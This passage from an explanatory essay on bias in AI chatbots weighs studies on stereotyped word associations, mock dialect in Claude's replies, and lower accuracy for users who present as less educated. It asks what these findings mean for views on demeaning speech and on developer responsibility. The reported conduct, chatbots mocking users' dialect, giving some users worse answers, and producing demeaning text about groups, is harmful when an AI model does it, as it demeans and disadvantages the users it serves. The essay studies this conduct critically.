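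Apsel and Jones then tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause", for example, is neutral in itself but often appears near words like "damage", while "restore" appears near words like "peace". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, writing out the steps lets some models detect a stereotype and avoid it. This would fit Sun and colleagues' explanation and the finding that reasoning helped least with words such as "dark" and "fat", which have many uses unrelated to people.

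These models are no longer current either, and pairing words is very different from replying to a user. The results give good reason to expect that rates have changed since 2024 and differ between companies, but they are not enough to estimate the rate for today's chatbots. Google's warnings about African and Algerian men in August 2026 show that openly demeaning text still reached the public, but not how often.

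### What the findings mean for the four views

Some people think that demeaning someone takes a disrespectful mind, but these studies give little reason to think the models have one. Hofmann and colleagues do write of racism that models maintain "on a deeper level". But if GPT-3.5 had a settled contempt for speakers of African American English, its replies to them should have shown it, and those speakers rated the replies comparatively well. The studies are more useful for judging developers. Published evidence has shown since 2024 that testing only for open slurs misses a great deal, so a company that still tests only for them is harder to excuse.

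For people who judge whether text is demeaning by its public meaning, the mock dialect in Claude's replies is the clearest finding. They can see what it means without comparing replies to different users, and it fits a long tradition of mocking how poor people and foreigners speak. Fleisig and colleagues' ratings also matter to them, since the raters know how a phrase sounds in their own community. The word-pairing scores matter much less, because almost nobody reads lists of word pairings.

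None of these studies followed real users to see how the replies affected them, which is what someone who cares about effects would most want to know. The closest evidence comes from the results on Claude's accuracy. A student who gets a wrong answer about science because of how she introduced herself has been set back, whether or not the wording was rude. But the students were imaginary, and nobody has shown that real users with little education lost as much.

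The evidence most strongly supports the view that companies are responsible for their systems. Eloundou and colleagues found differences that no user could have noticed, and showed that they became much smaller during training. OpenAI also published the instructions it uses to pass a user's name to its models, so outsiders can run similar tests with their own requests. A company with access to millions of conversations can hardly claim that differences like the one in HIDDEN are impossible to find.
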